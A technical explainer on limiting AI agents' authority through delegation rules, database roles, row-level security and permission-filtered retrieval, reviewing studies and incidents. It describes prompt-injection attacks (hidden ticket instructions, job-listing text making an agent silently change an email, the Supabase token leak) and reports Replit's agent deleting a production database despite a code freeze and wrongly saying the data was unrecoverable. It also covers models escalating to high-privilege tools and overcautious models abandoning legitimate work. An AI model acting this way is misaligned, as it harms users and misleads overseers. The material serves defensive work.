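### Five layers of principals

Larger applications have more than one agent. The assistant may start a sub-agent, another model with its own instructions and tools, to do part of the work. Surapani and colleagues organise everyone involved into a five-layer principal hierarchy:

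| Layer | Principal | In the support company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user or data subject | Ana or Ben |
| 1 | Operator | The company, which chooses the tools and sets policy |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent, which plans the work | The support assistant |
| 3 | Sub-agents | A summariser that the assistant starts |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | The ticket store, database and payment service |

They call Layer 0 the source of legitimate authority. That description fits a person whose agent reads her own email. It fits Ben less well, because his right to issue refunds comes from his employer, in Layer 1. The order of the layers still makes sense for a single task, because Ben starts the task and nothing below him should exceed what he asked for.

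The layers describe who passed authority to whom, and the researchers keep a separate record of where information came from. The ticket store appears in both, because the assistant needs permission to read it and the stranger's instructions come from it. A service deciding on a refund needs both records, since the layers show that Ben delegated the authority and the other record shows that a ticket prompted the call.

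### Why authority should only shrink

A sub-agent should have no more authority than the principal that gave it the work. If P₀ is what Ben allows for the task, P₁ what the assistant receives and P₂ what the summariser receives, then:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂

Without this rule, an agent could gain permissions by starting a sub-agent that has them. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a user has asked to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent hands the work to a finance sub-agent without passing on its read-only restriction. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service pays. Every component authenticates correctly, but the payment service has no way to detect that the user asked only for a summary.

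Token exchange doesn't prevent this automatically. A token can list earlier actors, so the payment service might see that the request came from the finance sub-agent, and before that from the assistant. But under RFC 8693, services must base their decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The RFC also doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last, so the authorization server has to enforce that at each exchange.

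Some tokens make the rule mathematical. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but from which no holder can remove them. The service creates the first signature from a secret key K and an identifier, and each caveat c produces a new signature from the previous one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

HMAC is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The assistant can add the caveat "ticket 4812 only" and give the summariser the result, s₁. The summariser can add another caveat, but it can't remove the first because it can't recover s₀. The service holds K, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that the request satisfies every caveat. This works only if the service can evaluate the caveats. A payment service can't enforce "only for summarising", for example, because it has no information about what the agent is doing.

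The company may want a payments agent that can issue refunds and an assistant that can't. This arrangement can still follow the rule if Ben authorises the payments agent directly. The payments agent's authority is then a subset of Ben's, although not of the assistant's, and the assistant only passes along the details.

An agent that works for several people is harder to get right. If the payments agent holds tokens from both Ana and Ben, it must use the one that came with the current request. If it tries each token until one works, Ana's request can run with Ben's permissions, which is the same confused deputy problem that Hardy described in a compiler.

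Reducing authority also doesn't stop harmful text from travelling back up the chain. A summariser that can only read tickets can't issue the refund, but it can include the hidden instructions in its summary. The assistant then reads them with whatever permissions it still has. So while the assistant waits for the summary, neither its token nor the summariser's should include Ben's refund permission.

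### Guidance from Microsoft, AWS and NIST

Microsoft and AWS both recommend limits at several levels, but they divide the work differently:

| Where the limit applies | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent role | A lasting identity with a named owner and a minimal role built around small tasks | Broad limits on what the agent can ever do, including a fixed ceiling on its permissions |
| Session or single call | Extra privileges for one workflow, through temporary roles, short-lived tokens or approvals | Temporary credentials that cover only the current operation |
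| User | Establish whether the agent acts for itself, for a user or for both, and log the user | Pass the user's identity along, and let the resource apply that user's limits |

Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task. The agent keeps one identity, which the company can review and disable, and its extra privileges are temporary. Its log entries should show the agent, role, effective scope, resource and action, the user it acted for, and an identifier that links the agent's call to what happened in the downstream system. The company could then trace a refund back to Ben's session, which it could not do from a log of the model's replies alone.

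AWS's ceiling, called a permission boundary, still holds if someone later widens the agent's ordinary policy by mistake. The user's identity also has to reach the service. AWS's AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools, uses a single role for each gateway, and this role must cover everything the connected tools need. The gateway can pass on the user's identity so that a downstream service can apply narrower limits. If the payment service did not use that identity, the gateway's role would act much like the shared account, and Ana's refund would go through.

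NIST has not finished its guidance yet. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a user, how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, and how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. The proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise and, for now, excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses.

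In September, NIST (2026) finalized more general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, it continued its series on agent identity with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the agent project, has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre eventually wants to publish a guide with example systems built from commercial products.

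### Are OAuth scopes too coarse?

A common objection is that OAuth can't express what a user delegated. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify the purpose, relevant documents, permitted recipients or number of calls. Likewise, `refunds:issue` allows a $9,000 refund on the wrong order. OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a similar gap between the fine-grained control people expect for agents and what organisations have built.

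The company could define narrower scopes, but a separate scope for every order and amount would be role explosion again. There are better replies:

- Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let an application ask for structured permissions instead of a label. Ben's token could allow one refund on one order, up to $80.
- Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry details of the original request through a chain of services, so that each service could check them.
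- AuthZEN gives services a standard way to ask a separate policy system about each call. The token then doesn't need to contain every rule, and the policy system can use current facts such as the order's payment history.

MCP also lets a connector determine the required scopes from a call's arguments. For example, a connector could require one scope for refunds up to $500 and another for larger ones.

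A coarse scope is also less dangerous if the service treats it as only one of several limits. The payment service can check for `refunds:issue` and then do its own checks of Ben's role, the order and the amount. The objection is strongest against services that check only the scope.

These replies work well for refunds because Ben can specify the order and the amount in advance. Surapani and colleagues argue that the remaining problem is translating a request in ordinary language into limits that a service can enforce, which a better token format doesn't solve. If Ben asks the assistant to "triage these tickets", he can't list every operation the assistant will need until someone has read the tickets. If the assistant reads them and writes the list, the people who sent the tickets can influence what is on it.

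## Can the model itself be trusted to respect roles?

A language model can interpret a vague request such as "triage these tickets" far better than a fixed rule can, so a developer might let it decide access as well. The application would tell the model that Ana is a support agent and what support agents may do, and the model would refuse everything else. A developer could add these instructions to a prompt in an afternoon. A more ambitious approach is to train the model on examples until it refuses without being given the rules each time.

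Both versions replace a table lookup, which gives the same answer every time, with a prediction that can change with the wording of the question, the length of the policy or a stranger's text in a ticket. Databases are a good place to measure how often the prediction is wrong, because ordinary code can work out the right answer.

### Four roles and 55,000 questions

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, started from Spider and BIRD, two collections of plain-English questions paired with the SQL queries that answer them. They gave each database four roles:

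- Role 1 may read everything.
- Role 2 may read only some of the tables.
- Role 3 may use every table but see only some of the columns.
- Role 4 may read a few non-sensitive tables and some aggregated values.

This produced about 19,600 test queries from Spider and 35,800 from BIRD. A deterministic policy engine then worked out the correct decision for each. If T is the set of tables open to the user and C(t) is the set of columns open in table t, a query y complies with the policy when

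tables(y) ⊆ T, and columns(y, t) ⊆ C(t) for every table t in y

The right answer is "permit" if the tables and columns the user may read are enough to answer the question, and "deny" otherwise. A user who may read a table of students but not its email column should get "deny" for a question about students' emails.

The researchers compared three designs. In the single-step design, one model reads the policy and the question, then either writes the query or refuses. In the second, one model writes the query without seeing the policy, and another model, the verifier, checks the query against the policy. The third fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on Spider examples split about evenly between permissions and refusals.

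The scores treat refusal as the positive class. Precision is therefore the share of refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of forbidden queries that the system refused. F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R). With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of .912 and a recall of .708 on Spider in the single-step design, for an F1 of .797. The verifier changed these to .893, .862 and .877. For every 1,000 forbidden queries, those figures mean:

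| Design | Forbidden queries refused | Forbidden queries let through | Legitimate queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 708 | 292 | About 68 |
| With a verifier | 862 | 138 | About 103 |

The model with an F1 of .797 lets through 292 of every 1,000 forbidden queries, a rate that would make a database unusable. Adding the verifier roughly halves the leaks but blocks about 50% more legitimate queries.

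The verifier raised F1 for the other models too, again without worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gained more than GPT-4o-mini did, and DeepSeek-R1 gained less:

| Model writing the query | Spider, single step | Spider, verifier | BIRD, single step | BIRD, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .797 | .877 | .701 | .852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | .832 | .883 | .757 | .851 |
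| Llama 3.1 8B | .713 | .871 | .633 | .839 |
| Mistral 7B | .599 | .874 | .552 | .816 |

The verifier scores are close together, probably because GPT-4o-mini was the verifier in every row and made the final decision. When Mistral 7B checked GPT-4o-mini's queries instead, F1 on Spider fell to .671, and nearly half of the refusals were wrong. A verifier doesn't always help. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored .832 on Spider in a single step but .775 with a verifier.

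Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider, an F1 of .933 for Mistral 7B. At a recall of .929, the model still lets through 71 of every 1,000 forbidden queries. On BIRD, which it was not trained on, its F1 was .663. A company that fine-tunes a model on its current database therefore has reason to worry that the model will become less accurate as the database changes.

Every design performed worse with longer policies, which large companies tend to have. On BIRD, the verifier design's F1 fell from .90 with policies of about 2,700 characters to .69 with about 22,700.

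Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. An application that searched the reply for SQL and ran it would carry out the request the model had just refused. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, found a similar "refusal cliff" in a benchmark of 21,502 cases. A model could apply the role's rules correctly in its reasoning and still end with a query that broke them. They also found that fine-tuning and worked examples did little to reduce violations.

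The policy engine in the first experiment is a good argument against using a model as the verifier. Once a query exists, the verifier only has to list its tables and columns and compare them with the user's permissions, and a parser can do that without a 14% miss rate.

Company rules are often messier than database permissions. The 2025 benchmark OrgAccess gives a model an employee's permissions and a request, and the model must choose between full access, partial access and rejection. Easy cases involve one permission and hard cases five. When Klisura and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on it, the average F1 over the three answers was .288 on easy cases and .195 on hard ones. Adding a verifier raised these to .379 and .253. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, also had trouble when several rules interacted. A language model generated most of the cases, so mistakes in the answer key may explain part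 of the low scores.

### Training the roles into a model

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) left the rules out of the prompt. They invented two organisations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive directly supervises everyone else, and in the other, four department managers come in between. Models learned from 6,000 examples per dataset which roles could make which requests. At test time they received only the request and the role.

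The researchers tried small classifiers from the BERT family, larger language models that answered only true or false, and language models that either answered the request or refused it. They tested six models of each kind. These are the error rates on requests adapted from an existing dataset:

| Approach | Forbidden requests granted | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 18.3% to 58.1% | 4.0% to 6.6% |
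| Language model, true or false | 20.0% to 31.0% | 5.2% to 11.5% |
| Language model, answer or refuse | 24.0% to 34.0% | 16.7% to 23.3% |

Even the best system granted nearly a fifth of the forbidden requests. The test was hard because a clustering program had assigned requests to roles by similarity, and the resulting policy often had no obvious logic. But the small classifiers did no better on a second dataset with realistic job duties, where the best one granted 27.9% of forbidden requests.

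Policies learned through training are also hard to change. If the support company decided that agents could issue refunds up to $20, an administrator could update a permission table in a minute. A model that had learned the old policy from examples would need new examples, more training and retesting.

Two methods from 2026 have much lower error rates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, put permission labels on the user, the documents and the tools, and include these labels in the model's input. They then fine-tune the model to write three things before it answers: which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. In their notation, X is the input, T this written reasoning and Y the answer:

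π(Y, T | X) = π(T | X) · π(Y | X, T)

The model's answer thus depends on a decision it has already written down. The tests covered three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on five datasets involving stored knowledge, supplied documents and tool calls. The models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests. On authorised tool calls they were 94.5% to 96.1% accurate, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Performance fell more elsewhere, and Mistral 7B lost about ten percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

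When users with no permissions asked about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, Qwen3-1.7B still answered 6.54% of their requests, even when nobody tried to trick it. The two larger models answered none.

Li and colleagues also inserted false statements into the written reasoning, such as a claim that an authorised user's permissions did not match. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%, which is good evidence that the reasoning controls the answer. It also suggests that an attacker who could get the model to write "match" might control the answer too.

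For documents and tools, ordinary code could replace the method. Once somebody has labeled every document and tool, one line of code can check whether the required labels are a subset of the user's. The method is more useful for knowledge stored in the model itself. An administrator can't restrict a model's knowledge of chemistry as they would a database table, so somebody or something has to judge what each question is about.

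Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, change the model's internal activity instead of its weights. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers found that telling a model about different permissions shifts these states in consistent directions, most of which fit in a small subspace. Their method, Permit, learns a matrix R that projects a hidden state h into such a subspace, and an adjustment for each permission level k:

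z = Rh, z′ = Wₖz + bₖ, h′ = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z)

Here Wₖ and bₖ are the learned adjustment and α sets its strength. The rest of the model stays frozen. In a test with medical, financial, logistics and personnel records, the model had restricted information in its input and had to use only what the user's level allowed. The leakage rate is the share of answers that disclosed something beyond that level:

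| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| Permit | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Permit kept the answers useful, and on Qwen2.5-7B they were much more accurate than with rules in the prompt. It is also more secure than a role prompt, because the application selects the adjustment and a user can't alter it by claiming to be an administrator. When the researchers tried attacks of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, leakage was 14.0% with the role prompt and 1.0% with Permit. But they offer no formal guarantee, and they describe Permit as strengthening existing access control rather than replacing it.

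### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

A model can respect every role and still use more power than it should. Suppose `query_db` times out while Ana is looking up an order. The model could retry the query, or it could use `run_python` to write a program that reads the whole database. Ana is allowed to use both tools, so a role check permits either action.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models use high-privilege tools when low-privilege ones would do. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios has a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones. Any of the six can complete the task. Two other models and then human reviewers checked this, since using a high-privilege tool is reasonable when the low-privilege ones can't do the job. The simulation made low-privilege tools fail with temporary faults such as connection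 errors, and gave the model up to five turns. A run counted as over-privileged if the model used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate at 64.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Claude's rates for the separate types of risk imply an overall rate of about 2.6%.

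Tool failures made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a high-privilege tool. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in another 13 after one low-privilege tool failed and in 35 more after two failed. A human employee might also lose patience after two errors, so the later choices are less alarming than the early ones. But an attacker who can make a service fail may be able to push an agent towards high-privilege tools.

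General safety training didn't reduce over-privileged tool use. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful tasks raised refusals by Qwen2.5-7B from 21.6% to 85.8% on a test of harmful requests, but the model's over-privileged tool use also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because a task like looking up an order is harmless, so there is nothing to refuse. Instructions to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating did reduce over-privileged use, but their effect weakened once tools began to fail.

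Training models specifically on this problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for finishing the task with low-privilege tools and a penalty for escalating too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests. A version of the smaller Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting reached 18.9%. A company can still reduce the rate to zero for a particular task by withholding the powerful tool, as deterministic tool-call policies do.

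### Results on current models

Many of these figures describe outdated models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but those two are recent enough that their low rates are probably a better guide to current products than Llama's 55.9%. The 292 leaks in 1,000 are not a sound estimate of a 2026 assistant's error rate.

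*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a November benchmark of agents doing company work, tests current models, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The leading models almost never took a consequential action without verification once they had inspected the state of the relevant systems. If graded only on final actions, Gemini 4 Neon would score above 90% on the benchmark's harder set.

The agents' main weakness was opening a record before finding the rule that said who could see it. How much this matters depends on the setting, and ignoring harm from reads alone would change some models' scores by more than 30 percentage points. The benchmark counts such reads as violations because nobody can undo reading a confidential file. That seems right for a company's personnel records. Early reads also matter for ticket 4812, because hidden instructions could make the model send out anything it has read.

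Caution also caused problems, as the most cautious models abandoned between a third and nearly half of the legitimate work. An enforcement point helps with both problems. It checks Ana's permission before the record opens, so the model doesn't have to find the rule first. Since a forbidden call will fail, the developer can tell the model to attempt routine work instead of giving up whenever it is unsure.

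### Withholding what permitted data reveals

The strongest argument for a role-aware model is that it could protect information that no single permission covers. Fei and Yang give the example of a user who may see employees' hourly wages and hours worked but not their salaries. If someone earned $30 an hour and worked 1,800 hours, their pay was $54,000. A query for the two permitted columns passes every table and column check. A role-aware model could detect that the user is trying to work out confidential salaries and decline to do the calculation.

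Ordinary role checks can't control what a reader could conclude from the data, because they look only at which columns a query uses. The problem gets worse as models improve, since a capable assistant can combine hundreds of permitted documents into a conclusion that no employee would have had time to reach.

The protection is limited, though, because a user who can see both columns can multiply them without help, or ask for the wages today and the hours tomorrow. If salaries must stay secret, the company should stop giving that role both columns. A model's restraint helps most when the user couldn't easily make the inference alone.

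There is also little evidence on how well models do it. Fei and Yang leave inference out of their benchmark, and Klisura and colleagues score only clear-cut permissions. The Permit experiment comes closer because the restricted facts were already in the model's input, but the application could have removed the restricted fields beforehand.

### Why the model's check should only subtract

Even a model that rarely makes mistakes is vulnerable if an attacker can keep trying until one request gets through. Researchers have already used crafted inputs to override SQL restrictions written in a prompt. Companies let people decide who gets access even though people make mistakes, and a future model that wrongly granted one forbidden request in 10,000 might be more reliable on average than the people who maintain the permission tables.

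A permission table can also contain mistakes, but an administrator can read it, find the faulty entry and correct it. No one can inspect a model's weights and list what Ana may do. The model also processes the attacker's text while deciding, which a table lookup never does. In the account-deletion test by Stettler and colleagues, a hard limit on tools was far more reliable than the models' judgement.

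The two checks work well together if the model can refuse a call but never grant one:

call runs = (enforcement point allows it) AND (model does not object)

With this rule, the enforcement point blocks forbidden actions even when the model misses them. If hidden text in ticket 4812 leads the model to treat Ana as a manager, the refund still fails. The model's check adds protection where the role is too broad, for example when a support agent's role permits an email containing 400 customers' addresses. The check will also block some legitimate work in these cases, so the company needs a way to appeal refusals.

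Before relying on the extra check, the company should test whether the model responds to permissions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) evaluates guardrails by keeping the operation fixed and changing the permission. The support company could send the same refund request with Ana's role and then with Ben's, in many different wordings. The model is ignoring the role if it allows both requests or refuses both, and refusing both means it has learned to avoid refunds.

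Disagreements between the two checks are also useful. Ana has no reason to request a refund through the assistant, so if the model calls `issue_refund` in her session and the enforcement point blocks the call, someone should look at what the model had just read.

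## Roles enforced at the database and the document index

A database can reject a query regardless of what text led the model to write it. A developer loses this protection by giving the model an account with full read and write access and relying on the prompt to forbid certain queries. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) tested this setup in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*.

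### Restrictions written in the prompt

The researchers built a mock job-listing site with a chatbot that answered questions by writing SQL. It used GPT-3.5, a PostgreSQL database and Langchain, a library for connecting models to other software. The chatbot's database account could run any statement on any table. In an attack the researchers call prompt-to-SQL injection, an attacker's text makes the model write a harmful query, which the application then runs.

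Researchers ran each of seven attacks 30 times. With Langchain's default prompt, a user could delete a table, change someone's record or read everyone's details just by asking. The researchers then added a rule against changing any data and a rule limiting each user to their own records. These rules stopped some simple attempts, but for each rule, an attack written to defeat it succeeded in all 30 runs.

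The last two attacks were indirect. The attacker put text in a job listing, and the harm came when someone else asked the chatbot about the listings. One attack made the chatbot claim that there were no jobs. It always worked on a chatbot that runs one query per question, and worked 60% of the time on an agent that can run several. The other attack worked only on the agent. It made the agent replace another user's email address, which could let the attacker take over the account, and then answer the original question without mentioning the change.

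The researchers repeated the four attacks on restricted prompts with six other models from 2023. Most of the attacks worked on the models that were reliable enough to run the chatbot. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and the email attack failed on it. All these models are obsolete, so the success rates are weak evidence about current assistants. But the database account's permissions still determine how much damage a successful attack can do.

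### Four defences and their costs

Pedro and colleagues then added a chatbot to a bookstore application with about 212,000 books and two million reviews. They repeated the attacks there and tried four defences:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks it stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database role | The chatbot's account may only read | The four that changed or deleted data | Negligible |
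| Query rewriting | A parser adds a filter to queries on sensitive tables | The two that read other people's data | 1.87 ms |
| Preloading | The application puts the user's own records in the prompt, so the chatbot need not query them | The same two | 0.7 ms |
| Guard model | A second model checks query results for hidden instructions | The two indirect attacks | 0.35 to 0.51 s |

A database role and query rewriting together stop six of the seven attacks and add about two milliseconds. Permissions can't prevent the seventh, a false claim that there are no jobs, because the user was entitled to read the listing that contained the attacker's text. Only the guard model caught it, and an attacker can try to fool that model too.

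Query rewriting would work like this for Ana. The model writes `SELECT name, email FROM customers`, and the parser turns it into:

```sql
SELECT name, email
FROM (SELECT * FROM customers WHERE agent = 'ana') AS c;
```

The outer query can now read only Ana's customers, however it is written. The application takes her name from the session, so the method works even if all users share one database account. However, the parser has to recognise every mention of the table in every query, and it doesn't filter queries that reach the database another way. PostgreSQL can apply the same filter itself, through a feature called row-level security.

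### A database role for Ana

Suppose the company has 5,000 customers and assigns each one to a support agent, whose login name is in the `agent` column. Ana has 40 of them. The table also has a `card_token` column that support agents don't need. An administrator could set up Ana's access as follows:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_read;
CREATE ROLE ana LOGIN IN ROLE support_read;

GRANT SELECT (id, name, email, agent)
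  ON customers TO support_read;

ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_customers ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO support_read
  USING (agent = current_user);
```

The first two lines create a role for reading and make Ana a member. The `GRANT` lets members read four columns and gives them no right to change anything. The policy then limits which rows they can read. PostgreSQL tests the policy's condition on each row, and `current_user` is the database user running the query, here `ana`.

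If the model asks for every customer in Ana's session, the result depends on how it words the query:

| Query from the model | What PostgreSQL returns |
|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM customers` | "Permission denied", because `*` includes `card_token` |
| `SELECT name, email FROM customers` | Ana's 40 customers, with no error |
| `SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE agent = 'carl'` | No rows, with no error |
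| `DELETE FROM customers` | "Permission denied" |

According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database applies the policy before any conditions in the query, except for functions guaranteed not to leak data. The model therefore can't write a condition that returns the other 4,960 customers.

Because the filtering is silent, the assistant may report a partial count as the total. If Ana asks how many customers the company has, the query returns 40, which counts only her own customers. The application should tell the model that the results cover only Ana's customers. For jobs such as backups, which need every row, an administrator can make PostgreSQL raise an error instead of filtering.

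Row-level security is off by default. If an administrator turns it on for a table without writing a policy, ordinary users see no rows, which is the safe way to fail. But superusers and any role with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute skip the policies, and so does the table's owner unless an administrator forces the policies to apply to the owner too. An application that connects with the account that created its tables will therefore normally see every row.

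Adding a policy can also widen access. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR, so if someone adds a policy that opens a whole region to support agents, Ana sees her own customers plus every other customer in the region. To narrow her access instead, the administrator has to mark the new policy as restrictive, which combines it with AND.

### What a read-only role leaves open

A read-only role protects the integrity of data because nobody can change or delete anything through it. Such a role would have prevented an accident in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

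Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But the development version and the live application shared one database, and the agent, which could write to it, deleted the data without any attacker involved. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reported that the company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a planning mode in which the agent cannot touch live code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. When a developer publishes an update, changes to the structure of the development database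 still carry over to production, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. These protections cover only the database that Replit manages, so a developer who connects a different one has to restrict it separately.

An agent that can only read live data can still disclose it. The hidden instructions in ticket 4812 tell the assistant to email order records to a stranger, and the database processes the query for those records as an ordinary read. Protecting confidentiality requires limits on which rows and columns the role can read, and those limits must apply to the account the agent uses.

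*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that the security firm General Analysis demonstrated on the MCP connector of Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. The assistant then reads a table of private access tokens and posts them as a message in the ticket, where the attacker can see them. The database had row-level security, but the connector used the `service_role` role, which bypasses it.

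Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) acknowledges that the connector ran with higher privileges and says there had been no reports of a customer losing data this way. It also says that row-level security remained fully enforced, which is consistent with the higher privileges because PostgreSQL enforced its rules as configured, including the exemption. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with models that detect dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it.

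The connector has a read-only mode, which runs SQL as a read-only database user and disables the other tools that make changes. It would have stopped the demonstrated attack, because the tokens reached the attacker through a database write. But if the assistant could also send email, the attacker could ask it to email the tokens instead. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

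Supabase recommends the read-only setting by default, but developers who write the connector's address by hand have to add it themselves. If they also leave out the setting that limits the connector to one project, it can reach all of their projects. Supabase's documentation tells developers to connect development data instead of production data, and not to give the connector to customers, because it acts with the developer's permissions. That rules it out for Ana's assistant, which needs to query the database as `ana`.

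The read-only rule should also be set in the database role rather than in the connector's code. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that a crafted query could escape the read-only mode of Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL connector, which enforced that mode in its own code. Anthropic retired the connector in May 2025, after Datadog reported the flaw, but in August people were still downloading an unpatched version 21,000 times a week.

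### How a connection pool can lose Ana's identity

Ana's row policy works only if her query reaches PostgreSQL with her identity attached. Opening a database connection takes time, so many applications keep a pool of open connections and assign one to each request. If every connection logs in as `support_app`, then `current_user` is `support_app` for everybody. Ana's query finds no customers, because none belong to an agent of that name. But if `support_app` owns the table, the policy doesn't apply and she gets all 5,000.

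The application can fix this by switching a borrowed connection to Ana's role before running her query. If it doesn't switch back afterward, the next query on that connection runs with Ana's permissions, even if it came from Ben.

Some pools cause a further problem by changing connections between transactions. Replit warns that its optional pooled connections work this way, so settings meant to last for a whole session don't. The application might set Ana's role on one connection and run her query on another. Setting the role inside the same transaction as the query avoids this:

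```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL ROLE ana;
SELECT name, email FROM customers;
COMMIT;
```

`SET LOCAL` lasts only until the transaction ends, so the next user doesn't inherit Ana's role.

This is adequate when developers write the SQL, but less so when a model does. The pool's login must be able to become any of the company's users, so a harmful query might switch roles. A separate login for each user removes the danger but needs more connections. Two connections each for 300 users would be 600, and PostgreSQL allows 100 by default. An option that needs fewer connections is to replace `query_db` with a few fixed queries, such as "find an order by number", and let ordinary code fill in Ana's identity. But the assistant then can't answer unusual questions about the data.

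PostgreSQL has had bugs in this area too. In one, *CVE-2024-10976*, the database could prepare a query under one role, reuse it under another and apply the wrong row policy. The developers fixed it in November 2024. A company that relies on row policies should install such fixes quickly and test the policies by running the same queries first as Ana and then as Ben.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

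Much of the information an assistant needs is in documents rather than database tables. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. It first splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When Ana asks a question, the application converts the question into a vector too and searches an index for the chunks with the closest vectors.

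Once a chunk the user isn't allowed to read is in the prompt, only the model's behavior keeps it out of the answer. The application therefore has to filter chunks by permission before adding them to the prompt. It can do this before, during or after the search.

Filtering after the search can lose results. Suppose the index has 10,000 chunks, Ana may read 1,000 of them, and the assistant requests the ten best. The search picks the 40 nearest chunks and then drops the ones Ana may not read. This leaves four on average instead of ten, although Ana may read hundreds more. pgEdge gives the same figures in its documentation for pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension for vector search, where 40 is the default number of candidates.

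The loss is much worse for people with narrow access:

| Share of chunks the user may read | Average left out of 40 | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 3% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 67% |

These chances assume that permissions are unrelated to the question's subject. In practice, Ana mostly asks about support matters and can read most of the support documents, so she would lose fewer results. A question about salaries might lose all of them. The empty result could also hint that restricted documents matched the question, since a search of only permitted documents would have returned some loosely related ones.

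The developer cigrainger found the same pattern in real data in *Making HNSW actually work with WHERE clauses*, searching 228,000 films for the ten best matches in a particular language. Filtering after the search returned all ten matches in English, which made up about 60% of the films, but at most one in Japanese (3%) and none in Korean (1%). Filtering during the search returned all ten every time.

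One remedy is to raise the number of candidates from 40 to 200, which would leave Ana with 20 chunks on average. Newer versions of pgvector can also keep searching until they have enough. For a user who may read very little, pgEdge's documentation suggests finding the permitted chunks first, then comparing all of them with the question. Google Cloud's *Filtered vector search in AlloyDB overview* recommends filtering during the search when the filter narrows the results moderately.

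Security depends more on which component does the filtering. If the database filters its search results before returning them, Ana's application never receives a forbidden chunk. If the application does the filtering, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers the filter insufficient on its own, because the application already has the chunk and one faulty check could put it in the prompt.

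*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protections, also finds late checks far riskier than early ones. It cites an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri in which row-level security reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If the baseline was also 1,000 queries, the difference is only two queries, which is weak evidence. A better reason to filter in the database is that a row policy also covers queries where a developer forgot to add a filter.

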